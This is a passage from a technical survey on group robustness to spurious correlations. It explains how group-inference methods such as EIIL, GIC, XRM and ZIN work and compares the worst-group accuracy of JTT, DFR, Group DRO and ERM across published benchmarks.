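Invariant learning looks for a classifier that is optimal in several environments at once. One such method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), multiplies the classifier's outputs by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalizes the classifier if changing w would lower the loss in any environment. EIIL, which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) introduced in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, turns this penalty around. It holds an ERM model f fixed and searches for the two environments that make the penalty as large as possible. If q_i(e) is the probability that example i belongs to environment e, and N is the number of examples, the penalty for each environment is the size of

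the gradient, with respect to w at w = 1, of (1/N) Σ_i q_i(e) × loss(w × f(x_i), y_i).

Suppose f relies only on the background, is always 95% confident and is right 95% of the time. Its output is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in favour of the class it predicts. The gradient is −0.147 for each correct prediction and +2.80 for each mistake. These cancel out across the whole data set, since 0.95 × 0.147 and 0.05 × 2.80 are both 0.14. Two environments with the same mix of examples would therefore have no penalty. Putting the mistakes in one environment and everything else in the other gives gradients of +0.14 and −0.14, the largest any split can produce.

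The same reasoning applies to any two-class model, because the gradient is negative for every correct prediction and positive for every mistake. A complete search therefore produces the split that JTT uses. Creager and colleagues found this on CivilComments, where they replaced the search with a faster approximation. This split also helps explain why partly trained reference models worked better on Waterbirds, since a model that has memorized its training data has no mistakes to separate. In practice, EIIL differs from JTT mainly in the next stage, which is IRM or Group DRO.

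Creager and colleagues found that both minority groups in Waterbirds fell mostly in the same inferred environment, though they don't report precision and recall. Group DRO on the inferred environments reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO with true groups. On CivilComments, it reached 67.0%, compared with 61.6% for ERM and 69.8% with true groups.

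### Comparing two data sets

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, use a second data set in which the spurious correlation has a different strength. Their method, GIC, trains a single layer on a network's features to predict the spurious attribute. Let s be its prediction and y the class label. GIC minimizes

cross-entropy between y and s in the training data − γ × KL(P_train(y | s) ‖ P_comparison(y | s)).

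KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The cross-entropy term favours predictions that match the label. The KL term favours predictions whose relationship to the label changes between the data sets, and γ sets the weight of the KL term. If s depended only on the bird, the KL term would be zero, assuming that the core feature has the same relationship to the label in both sets.

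Han and Zou mostly used the standard validation sets for comparison. The group counts show how much contrast these provide:

| Share of examples | Training set | Validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds among images with water | 85.2% | 22.2% |
| Waterbirds among images with land | 1.6% | 22.2% |
| Blond people among women | 24.2% | 25.2% |
| Blond people among men | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The training and validation sets differ strongly in Waterbirds, because its makers balanced the backgrounds in the validation set, but barely differ in CelebA. Han and Zou point out that without a difference between the sets, GIC reduces to inferring groups with ERM, so the comparison probably contributes little to its good results on CelebA. Those results may come from the simple predictor, one layer on features from a network that had not been trained on CelebA.

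The comparison set doesn't need class labels, since a version of GIC compares features instead. If there is no second set, Han and Zou build one by sampling equally from the examples a first model gets right and those it gets wrong, so the method again relies on a model's mistakes. GIC's recall for minority groups was above 60% on all four data sets they tested and above 80% on CelebA, CivilComments and coloured digits. Its precision was higher than ERM's or EIIL's on almost all the data sets.

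### Twin networks

Cross-risk minimization (XRM), from Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, judges each training example with a network that has not seen it:

1. Split the training set into random halves and train one of two twin networks on each.
2. During training, have each twin predict the labels of the other's half. If a prediction is confident and differs from the label, probably replace the label with the prediction.
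3. When training has converged, flag every example whose original label at least one twin gets wrong.
4. Combine the flag with the class label to form groups.

With C classes and a predicted probability of p, the chance of replacing the label is (p − 1/C) × C/(C − 1). For two classes this is 2p − 1, so a 90% confident prediction replaces the label 80% of the time and a 55% confident one 10% of the time.

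Replacing labels makes the twins rely more on the shortcut. If the labels stayed the same, each twin would learn to classify many minority examples correctly, and XRM would miss those examples. Suppose one twin confidently classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird. The other twin then trains on that image with the label "landbird", which strengthens its association between land and landbirds. On Waterbirds, almost all the examples with replaced labels belonged to the two minority groups.

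XRM assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn. It uses no group labels, even for tuning, because Pezeshki and colleagues choose the twins' hyperparameters by the number of replaced labels. The twins also assign the validation-set groups used to tune the final model. The paper does not report precision or recall, but the next table compares worst-group accuracy with inferred and true groups.

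| Data set | Group DRO, true groups | Group DRO, XRM groups | Subsampling, true groups | Subsampling, XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 77.7% |
| CelebA | 88.3% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 73.4% | 72.1% | 52.4% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments | 73.8% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 44.6% |

With Group DRO, XRM's groups work about as well as the true ones. With subsampling, they are much worse on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

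On coloured digits with 25% wrong labels, Group DRO scored 69.7% with XRM's groups and 10.1% with the two environments that came with the data. Colour matched the label in 80% of one environment and 90% of the other, so a classifier that used colour did fairly well in both. XRM instead separated the digits whose colour did not match the label. The result suggests that XRM can still work when some labels are wrong, as long as the twins learn the colour rather than the label errors.

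### Group labels behind the scores

GEORGE, ExMap, NSF and XRM use no group labels. In their main results, EIIL and GIC use group labels only for model selection, and other experiments test both methods without them. The scores below come from different papers, so small differences between methods mean little.

| Method and second stage | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE, Group DRO | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
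| ExMap, DFR | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| NSF | None | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| XRM, Group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| EIIL, Group DRO | Selection-only | 78.7% | 77.8% |
| EIIL, Group DRO | None | 64.5% | 41.7% |
| GIC, Mixup | Selection-only | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| GIC, Mixup | None for early stopping | 80.1% | 86.9% |

Pezeshki and colleagues report EIIL's scores without group labels, and its CelebA score with them. EIIL's performance drops the most without the labels, which is consistent with its dependence on a reference model stopped at the right time.

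### Does better group inference raise worst-group accuracy?

Han and Zou argue that it does. They inferred groups in three ways, then trained on each set of groups with four methods. One of these methods, Mixup, blends pairs of examples that share a class but differ in the spurious attribute, or that share the spurious attribute but differ in class. The table gives worst-group accuracies for the version of GIC with a labelled comparison set.

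| Training method and data set | ERM groups | EIIL groups | GIC groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, Waterbirds | 75.6% | 77.2% | 80.2% | 89.9% |
| Group DRO, CelebA | 77.2% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 87.2% |
| Subsampling, Waterbirds | 79.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% | – |
| Subsampling, CelebA | 78.5% | 82.8% | 86.1% | – |
| Upsampling, Waterbirds | 83.8% | 81.3% | 84.1% | – |
| Upsampling, CelebA | 81.5% | 84.8% | 87.2% | – |
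| Mixup, Waterbirds | 82.1% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| Mixup, CelebA | 80.6% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 89.3% |

GIC, which was generally the most accurate at finding minority examples, has the highest score of the three in every row. On average, it scores 2.3 points higher than EIIL and 5.0 points higher than ERM. But the choice of training method matters at least as much, changing GIC's score by 6.1 points on Waterbirds and 7.3 on CelebA.

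How much true groups improve on inferred ones also depends on the training method. With Group DRO, worst-group accuracy is higher with true groups than with GIC's by 9.7 points on Waterbirds and 5.1 on CelebA. With Mixup, the gap is 2.9 points on Waterbirds and disappears on CelebA. Han and Zou explain this by the kind of errors GIC makes. On CelebA, 92% of its errors were women misidentified as men, typically women with short hair. These errors hurt methods that resample, because they fill the inferred group of blond men with women. They do less harm in Mixup, where blending a long-haired woman with a short-haired one still weakens the link between blond hair and a typically female appearance.

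GEORGE's experiment with BiT features is stronger evidence that accurate groups matter, because it changed only the clusters and kept Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose by 33.6 points as precision went from 14% to 93%, even though recall fell from 88% to 68%. For a very rare group, precision can therefore matter more than recall. Still, accurate groups don't help if the next stage uses them badly, as when JTT upweighted only the true minority examples and left the classes unbalanced.

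### Why inference needs an assumption

All these methods need information beyond the training data to tell the spurious feature from the core one. If the label in Waterbirds depended on the habitat, with a 5% error rate, and someone then pasted in a bird that matched the label, the training images would look the same. But the background would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one, so a method that learned to ignore the background would ignore the feature it should use.

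Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, make this precise with coloured digits. Consider two ways to generate the data, each with two equally large environments:

- Shape is the core feature and matches the label 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- Colour is the core feature and matches the label 85% of the time. Shape matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

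Both processes produce the same data once the environments are pooled. Shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of examples, only shape matches in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Lin and colleagues proved more generally that whenever spurious features are related to the label, some other process generates the same distribution of inputs and labels, but with at least one of those spurious features as a core feature.

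They trained several methods on both versions and tested them on data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM, which had the true environments, did well on both. XRM's results also depend on which feature is core. In Pezeshki and colleagues' version of the experiment, XRM raised accuracy from 37% to 71% when shape was core and lowered it from 85% to 57% when colour was core.

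The methods use different assumptions to decide which feature is spurious. XRM relies on learning speed and treats the easier feature as spurious. EIIL relies on the reference model having learned the spurious feature, and NSF relies on that feature being strong. GEORGE and ExMap assume that the important groups form clusters. GIC uses a second distribution, in which only the spurious correlation should change. Group labels used only for model selection also make this distinction possible, because worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set shows which feature is misleading.

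An assumption can hold on one version of a data set and fail on another. Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in their coloured digits, where colour matched the label 85% of the time. With more than 20% wrong labels, colour was the better predictor, so ERM learned it, and EIIL matched or beat IRM with the original environments. With less than 10% wrong labels, shape was the better predictor, so ERM learned it and did well, but EIIL then treated shape as the feature to avoid and failed.

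### Using metadata to break the tie

Lin and colleagues propose using auxiliary information, such as when or where someone took a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns to divide the data by this information so that the spurious feature's relationship to the label varies as much as possible. At the same time, it trains a classifier that works across the divisions. Under some further assumptions, they proved that this identifies the core features if the auxiliary information meets two conditions, both of which are also necessary:

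- Once the core features are known, it says nothing more about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on it changes how that feature relates to the label.

EIIL violates the first condition because it can use the label to assign each example to an environment individually. For instance, it could put all the wrongly labelled digits in one environment, which would make even the core feature look unstable.

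In one test, models predicted whether people in CelebA images were smiling, with gender as the spurious attribute. ZIN received other attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not gender. With one of these attributes, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. This rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. EIIL reached 50.5%, and IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%.

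The choice of metadata matters as well as the amount. One test trained ZIN on satellite data from other continents and had it classify land cover in Africa. It scored 66.1% with location as the auxiliary information and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate helping to predict land cover, which violates the first condition. EIIL scored 64.8% without either, so poorly chosen metadata can be worse than a good guess about what the first model has learned.

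## How the families rank under the same conditions

Researchers who introduce a method usually compare its worst-group accuracy with that of older methods, but they rarely tune every method equally hard. Two studies, from 2021 and 2023, ran many methods under one protocol, and their results differ a good deal from those in the original papers.

### The tables in the original papers

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ERM and Group DRO. Kirichenko and colleagues later published a similar comparison for DFR and included Spread Spurious Attribute, another validation-group method. The table below combines the results from both papers.

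| Method | Family | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, JTT paper | – | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% | 61.3% |
| ERM, DFR paper | – | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% | 60.8% |
| JTT | Group-inference | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation-group | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% | 81.3% |
| DFR | Validation-group | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 81.5% |
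| Group DRO | Group-known | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 82.0% |

Liu and colleagues summarized their result by saying that JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. For each data set, the share of the gap closed is

(JTT − ERM) / (Group DRO − ERM).

This ratio is 75% on Waterbirds (14.1 / 18.8), 81% on CelebA, 48% on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments, with a mean of 75%. Averaging the accuracies before taking the ratio gives 78% (16.2 / 20.7).

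In these results, group labels for a small set give almost the same worst-group accuracy as group labels for every training example. JTT, which uses group labels only for model selection, is four to five points behind. Its average accuracy is also 4.2 points below ERM's, compared with 2.8 points for Group DRO.

### Retuning every method

Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM the same way as the methods meant to replace it. For each method, they drew 50 random hyperparameter combinations per data set, trained each combination five times, and selected by worst-group validation accuracy. Their study predates DFR and has no validation-group method, so it compares only the other two families.

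| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 39 |
| JTT | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 74 |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 39 |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 19 |
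| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 39 |

JTT's average is 0.6 points above ERM's, while Group DRO's is 7.0 points above. JTT therefore closes about 9% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. The same calculation on Liu and colleagues' figures gives 78%.

Most of the change comes from ERM, whose average is about 12 points higher than in the JTT paper. JTT's average is 3.3 points lower and Group DRO's is 1.5 points lower. If ERM's scores alone had changed, JTT would still have closed 46% of the gap, so JTT's lower scores also contributed.

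ERM probably improved because Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings. On the image data sets, Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and L2 penalty for ERM. On CelebA, their only pair with a penalty of 0.1 had a learning rate of 0.00001. Idrissi and colleagues got their best CelebA result for ERM with the same penalty and a learning rate of 0.0001. On Waterbirds, their best ERM run used batches of four images, whereas Liu and colleagues had fixed the batch size at 64. Access to group labels does not explain the difference, since both studies used them to select ERM's settings and stopping time.

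JTT may have scored lower partly because its hyperparameter search was too small. All methods got 50 draws, but JTT has two more hyperparameters than ERM, the length of the first round and the upweighting factor. On the image data sets, the ranges that Idrissi and colleagues list allow 105 combinations of learning rate, penalty and batch size for ERM, and 1,890 combinations for JTT once its two extra hyperparameters are included. Fifty draws can therefore cover almost half of ERM's combinations but less than 3% of JTT's. However, someone with a fixed computing budget would face the same difficulty, and each epoch of JTT took nearly twice as long as one of ERM.

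JTT's average gain of 0.6 points over ERM comes entirely from CivilComments, where it beat ERM by 6.5 points. The two were within 0.1 points on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and JTT was 4.1 points behind on CelebA. The CelebA result is very uncertain, because JTT's five repeats had a standard deviation of 7.7 points. If the repeats are independent, the average gain has a standard error of about one point.

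Class reweighting, which samples every class equally often, did better than JTT and has fewer hyperparameters. The two were almost level on CivilComments, as expected, because JTT's error set there is mostly toxic comments. But class reweighting is sensitive to its settings. Its five best runs on CivilComments ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%, so a search with fewer than 50 draws could easily have produced a much worse result.

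Class subsampling, which discards examples until the classes are equal in size, did worse than ERM on average, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it. On Waterbirds, it keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and the same number of the 3,682 landbirds. This leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, so the method discards most of a minority group.

The statistical tests support only a coarse ranking. Among the methods without group labels in training, the only significant difference was class subsampling's poor result on CivilComments. Among the group-known methods, the only significant difference was Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI. Without MultiNLI, group subsampling would have a higher average than Group DRO (82.2% compared with 81.3%).

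### All three families in one benchmark

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes all three families in a benchmark called SubpopBench, which covers 20 algorithms and 12 data sets: the four standard ones, four other image collections and four medical data sets. For each algorithm, the researchers tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, chose the best on the validation set and trained it again with three random seeds. They trained over 10,000 models in all.

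They repeated the comparison with three levels of label access:

- Full labels: group labels for the training and validation sets.
- Validation labels: group labels for the validation set only.
- No labels: no group labels in either set, with worst-class accuracy as the selection criterion.

When the training set has no group labels, group-based methods treat each class as a group. Group DRO then minimizes the loss on the class where it is highest. On Waterbirds, it can give more weight to all waterbirds but cannot single out those on land.

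The next table also includes class-balanced retraining, which fits a new last layer on the original training data, sampling equally from each class. With full labels, it appears to sample equally from each group instead. The averages cover the four data sets shown.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Full | 69.1% | 62.6% | 66.8% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
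| ERM | Validation | 69.1% | 57.6% | 69.5% | 63.2% | 64.9% |
| ERM | None | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| JTT | Full | 72.0% | 70.0% | 69.1% | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| JTT | Validation | 71.0% | 66.0% | 68.4% | 64.3% | 67.4% |
| JTT | None | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 58.9% |
| DFR | Full | 91.0% | 90.4% | 68.5% | 69.6% | 79.9% |
| DFR | Validation | 89.0% | 86.3% | 63.8% | 66.5% | 76.4% |
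| DFR | None | 89.0% | 73.7% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 72.7% |
| Group DRO | Full | 78.6% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 70.6% | 78.6% |
| Group DRO | Validation | 73.1% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | None | 73.1% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 61.5% | 66.8% |
| Class-balanced retraining | Full | 79.7% | 87.2% | 70.7% | 71.1% | 77.2% |
| Class-balanced retraining | Validation | 76.3% | 70.4% | 65.4% | 68.5% | 70.2% |
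| Class-balanced retraining | None | 76.3% | 69.6% | 65.4% | 67.8% | 69.8% |

With full labels, DFR and Group DRO are 1.3 points apart, and both are about ten points above JTT. JTT closes 25% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO, more than in Idrissi and colleagues' study but far less than the 75% originally reported.

Group DRO loses six points on average when it uses classes in place of groups. The loss is largest on CelebA, at 10.5 points, but Group DRO still beats ERM there by more than 20 points because the blond class is rare and contains the smallest group. On MultiNLI, where the three classes are the same size, Group DRO does no better than ERM when it uses classes.

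DFR should not need group labels for the training set, yet its scores drop when those labels are missing. On MultiNLI, it scores 63.8% both with validation labels and with no labels. This suggests that the benchmark balanced only the classes in both cases and used the validation labels just for selection. If so, the scores with full labels are a better guide to what DFR can do with a group-labelled validation set. Its high Waterbirds score without any labels is less surprising, because that validation set already has balanced backgrounds within each class.

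ERM never uses training group labels, so its results with full labels and with validation labels should be the same, and the gap between them is a rough measure of the benchmark's noise. That gap is 5.0 points on CelebA and 2.7 on MultiNLI, although the standard deviations across seeds are at most 1.5 points. The seeds do not capture the variation from choosing hyperparameters, because these were fixed before the final three runs. JTT is noisier on CelebA, with standard deviations of 10 to 12 points when group labels are available for selection.

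The small search may also have lowered Group DRO's score on Waterbirds. Its 78.6% is well below the 87.1% that Idrissi and colleagues obtained. Their five best runs all used the lowest learning rate in their range, usually with a strong penalty, and sixteen draws might easily miss such settings. In the same benchmark, group reweighting reached 86.9% on Waterbirds and averaged 79.5% over the four data sets, very close to DFR's average.

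Yang and colleagues also report averages over all 12 data sets, but these are hard to interpret because three columns of the summary table do not contain worst-group accuracy. For MIMICNotes, a data set of clinical notes, ERM with full labels has 83.1% in the summary table but a worst-group accuracy of 18.7% in the detailed results. For Living17, an image collection, the summary table uses average accuracy.

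### When higher worst-group accuracy lowers precision

Methods that rank well on worst-group accuracy can do worse on other measures, such as precision. The precision of a class is the share of examples assigned to it that belong to it. Yang and colleagues found that on several data sets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their least precise class. The table shows some of their results with validation labels.

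| Data set and method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Lowest class precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ERM | 57.6% | 95.0% | 76.3% |
| CelebA, JTT | 66.0% | 88.1% | 54.1% |
| CelebA, Group DRO on classes | 78.5% | 92.4% | 64.5% |
| CelebA, DFR | 86.3% | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| CheXpert, ERM | 41.7% | 88.6% | 42.3% |
| CheXpert, DFR | 75.4% | 78.9% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds, ERM | 69.1% | 84.1% | 60.7% |
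| Waterbirds, DFR | 89.0% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

On CelebA, the blond class almost certainly has the lowest precision, because it is much rarer. A model that labels more people as blond finds more of the blond men but also mislabels more people with other hair colours. If so, about 39% of DFR's "blond" predictions would be wrong, compared with 24% of ERM's. JTT did worse than DFR on all three measures.

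On Waterbirds, by contrast, DFR also improved precision. With balanced backgrounds in the test set, ERM often mistakes waterbirds for landbirds and landbirds for waterbirds, and relying less on the background reduces both errors. The trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision probably matters more when deployment data resemble CelebA or CheXpert, with a rare class and few minority examples. In a medical setting, low precision can mean many false alarms, and a small gain in worst-group accuracy may not justify them.

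### Why copied baselines mislead

The same method can score very differently in different studies. The table below gives the range for the two image data sets, using SubpopBench's results with full labels.

| Method and data set | Original papers | 2021 rerun | SubpopBench | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Waterbirds | 72.6%, 74.9% | 85.5% | 69.1% | 16.4 points |
| ERM, CelebA | 47.2%, 46.9% | 79.7% | 62.6% | 32.8 points |
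| JTT, Waterbirds | 86.7% | 85.6% | 72.0% | 14.7 points |
| JTT, CelebA | 81.1% | 75.6% | 70.0% | 11.1 points |
| Group DRO, Waterbirds | 91.4% | 87.1% | 78.6% | 12.8 points |
| Group DRO, CelebA | 88.9% | 86.9% | 89.0% | 2.1 points |
| DFR, Waterbirds | 92.9% | – | 91.0% | 1.9 points |
| DFR, CelebA | 88.3% | – | 90.4% | 2.1 points |

Many of these differences are larger than the differences between methods, so the methods can rank in almost any order in a table that mixes results from several studies. Both original tables mix results this way. Liu and colleagues took Group DRO's scores on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI from Sagawa and colleagues, who had adjusted for group size. For CivilComments, they trained Group DRO themselves without the adjustment.

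The table by Kirichenko and colleagues combines results from still more protocols. Its JTT and Group DRO scores are identical to those in the JTT paper, and its group subsampling scores are identical to those of Idrissi and colleagues. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the ERM and DFR image models with random crops and flips, whereas Liu and colleagues trained JTT without data augmentation. The ERM models were also selected without group labels, but the methods in the neighbouring rows used them for selection. Part of ERM's deficit in the table therefore comes from label access rather than the training method.

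A method's rank can also depend on which earlier results a paper copies into its table. In the DFR paper's table, DFR has the highest CivilComments score, 70.1%, but there is no CivilComments result for group subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues measured 71.8% for group subsampling, which would be higher than DFR's score if both studies scored the same groups.

Copying baseline results can also make a new method look better than it is. The SCER paper, for example, takes its low Group DRO baseline for Waterbirds, 78.6%, from SubpopBench.

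DFR's scores vary less, but still by more than some claimed improvements. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues report 92.9%, LaBonte and colleagues 92.4% for their own version, Chakraborty and colleagues 92.1%, and Yang and colleagues 91.0%. This 1.9-point range is larger than DFR's original lead over Group DRO on this data set, which was 1.5 points. The relative stability is plausible because DFR has little to tune and, according to Kirichenko and colleagues, does not depend much on how the first network was trained.

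The ERM row is a quick check on a published comparison. If ERM scores about 47% on CelebA, it was probably tuned lightly or without group labels, and much of the reported improvement might disappear with a stronger baseline. An ERM score near 80% is also unusual, since SubpopBench reached only 62.6% with a smaller search. The true benefit of a new method probably lies between its gain over a 47% baseline and its gain over an 80% one.

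No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have rerun all three families together on the four standard data sets. Recent papers still combine new runs with older scores, as the ProME paper did with GSR's. SubpopBench therefore remains the broadest direct comparison, despite its small hyperparameter search.

### The ranking that survives

The clearest result is that fitting with group labels helps more than fitting with the groups JTT infers. The table shows the differences in worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four standard data sets.

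| Comparison | Original papers | 2021 rerun | SubpopBench, full labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO minus DFR | +0.5 points | – | −1.3 points |
| Group DRO minus JTT | +4.6 points | +6.4 points | +9.7 points |
| DFR minus JTT | +4.1 points | – | +11.0 points |
| JTT minus ERM | +16.2 points | +0.6 points | +3.3 points |

Group DRO and DFR are effectively tied on average. Which one scores higher changes between studies, and both differences are smaller than the noise in SubpopBench. Labelling the whole training set therefore improves average worst-group accuracy little compared with labelling a validation set and fitting on it, at least when that set has enough minority examples. The exception is MultiNLI, where Group DRO beat DFR by 3.0 points in the original papers and by 7.5 in SubpopBench.

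Both methods beat JTT in every comparison, by four to eleven points, though the size of the lead is uncertain because JTT's scores vary so much. JTT's advantage over ERM is much less certain. It could be large over a lightly tuned ERM model and close to zero over one tuned thoroughly with group labels.

Class balancing is a stronger baseline for JTT than ERM. In the rerun by Idrissi and colleagues, class reweighting was 2.1 points ahead of JTT. In SubpopBench with validation labels, it averaged 72.9%, 5.5 points ahead of JTT. A new group-inference method should therefore beat class reweighting with the same tuning before anyone concludes that its inferred groups are useful.

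These results apply mainly to early group-inference methods. SubpopBench includes Learning from Failure, which averaged 60.7% with full labels, lower than ERM. It does not include newer methods such as AFR or XRM. If an independent study confirmed that Group DRO works as well with groups inferred by XRM as with the true ones, the gap between the group-known and group-inference families would nearly disappear on these data sets.

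The ranking also assumes a pretrained network. All these studies started their image models from ImageNet weights, and DFR relies on the resulting features. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the first network from scratch, DFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.9% on Waterbirds, but only from 88.3% to 85.0% on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently when they replaced ImageNet with larger and more varied pretraining collections. For someone with a small data set, the choice of pretrained network may matter as much as the choice between Group DRO and DFR.

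## Choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints with and without group labels

Group labels used only to choose hyperparameters and a checkpoint can raise worst-group accuracy by more than switching from ERM to Group DRO does. The gain depends mainly on the selection criterion one would otherwise use.

### Tuning for average accuracy

Liu and colleagues tuned three methods that need no group labels in training, once by worst-group validation accuracy and once by average validation accuracy. The table gives the worst-group test accuracies.

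| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Tuning JTT for average accuracy lowered its worst-group accuracy by 24.2 points on Waterbirds and 40.5 on CelebA. JTT then scored below plain ERM tuned with group labels, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

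Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker L2 penalty and longer training, the conditions under which a network memorizes its minority examples. Average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy because small groups barely affect it. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of the validation set, so raising accuracy on them from 40.6% to 81.1% adds less than 0.4 points to the average. Anyone tuning for the average would reject JTT's best settings for the worst group, which gave an average accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 95.6% for ERM.

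Idrissi and colleagues ran the same comparison on seven methods, choosing both the hyperparameters and the training epoch. The accuracies below are averages over the four standard data sets.

| Method | Group labels in training | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 points |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 points |
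| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 points |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 points |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 points |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 points |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 points |

Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training. In their results, using group labels only for selection adds 15.6 points to ERM selected by average accuracy (57.9%), while using them only for training adds at most 10.5, with group subsampling. Group subsampling also loses the least accuracy under poor selection, probably because its accuracy stays fairly stable across checkpoints during long training.

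The comparison matters less in practice than it seems to, because someone with group labels for the whole training set could hold some of them out for selection. It also measures the value of selection-only labels relative to selecting by average accuracy, which is close to the worst criterion available.

### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

Worst-class accuracy needs only class labels, which every validation set already has. To test it, Yang and colleagues recorded validation metrics throughout training and used each criterion to choose a stopping point. They compared each choice with an oracle, the stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each criterion lost relative to the oracle.

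| Criterion on the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert | Mean, 6 data sets | Mean, 12 data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 2.4 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Highest worst-class F1 | 2.6 | 13.4 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
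| Highest AUROC | 2.6 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 13.7 | 30.9 | 15.0 | 10.2 |

Class-balanced accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies, and F1 is the harmonic mean of a class's precision and its accuracy. The mean is over the six data sets that Yang and colleagues chose as representative, which do not include Waterbirds.

Most of the apparent conflict with Idrissi and colleagues disappears when the same selection criteria are compared. In both studies, selecting by average accuracy greatly reduces worst-group accuracy, by 15.0 points over the six data sets here and by 10 to 24 points in the other study. Idrissi and colleagues did not report results for selection by worst-class accuracy. On the four data sets that the studies share, stopping by average accuracy loses a mean of 10.8 points, while stopping by worst-class accuracy loses 2.7.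 Using worst-class accuracy therefore avoids most of the loss, at least when the only decision is when to stop.

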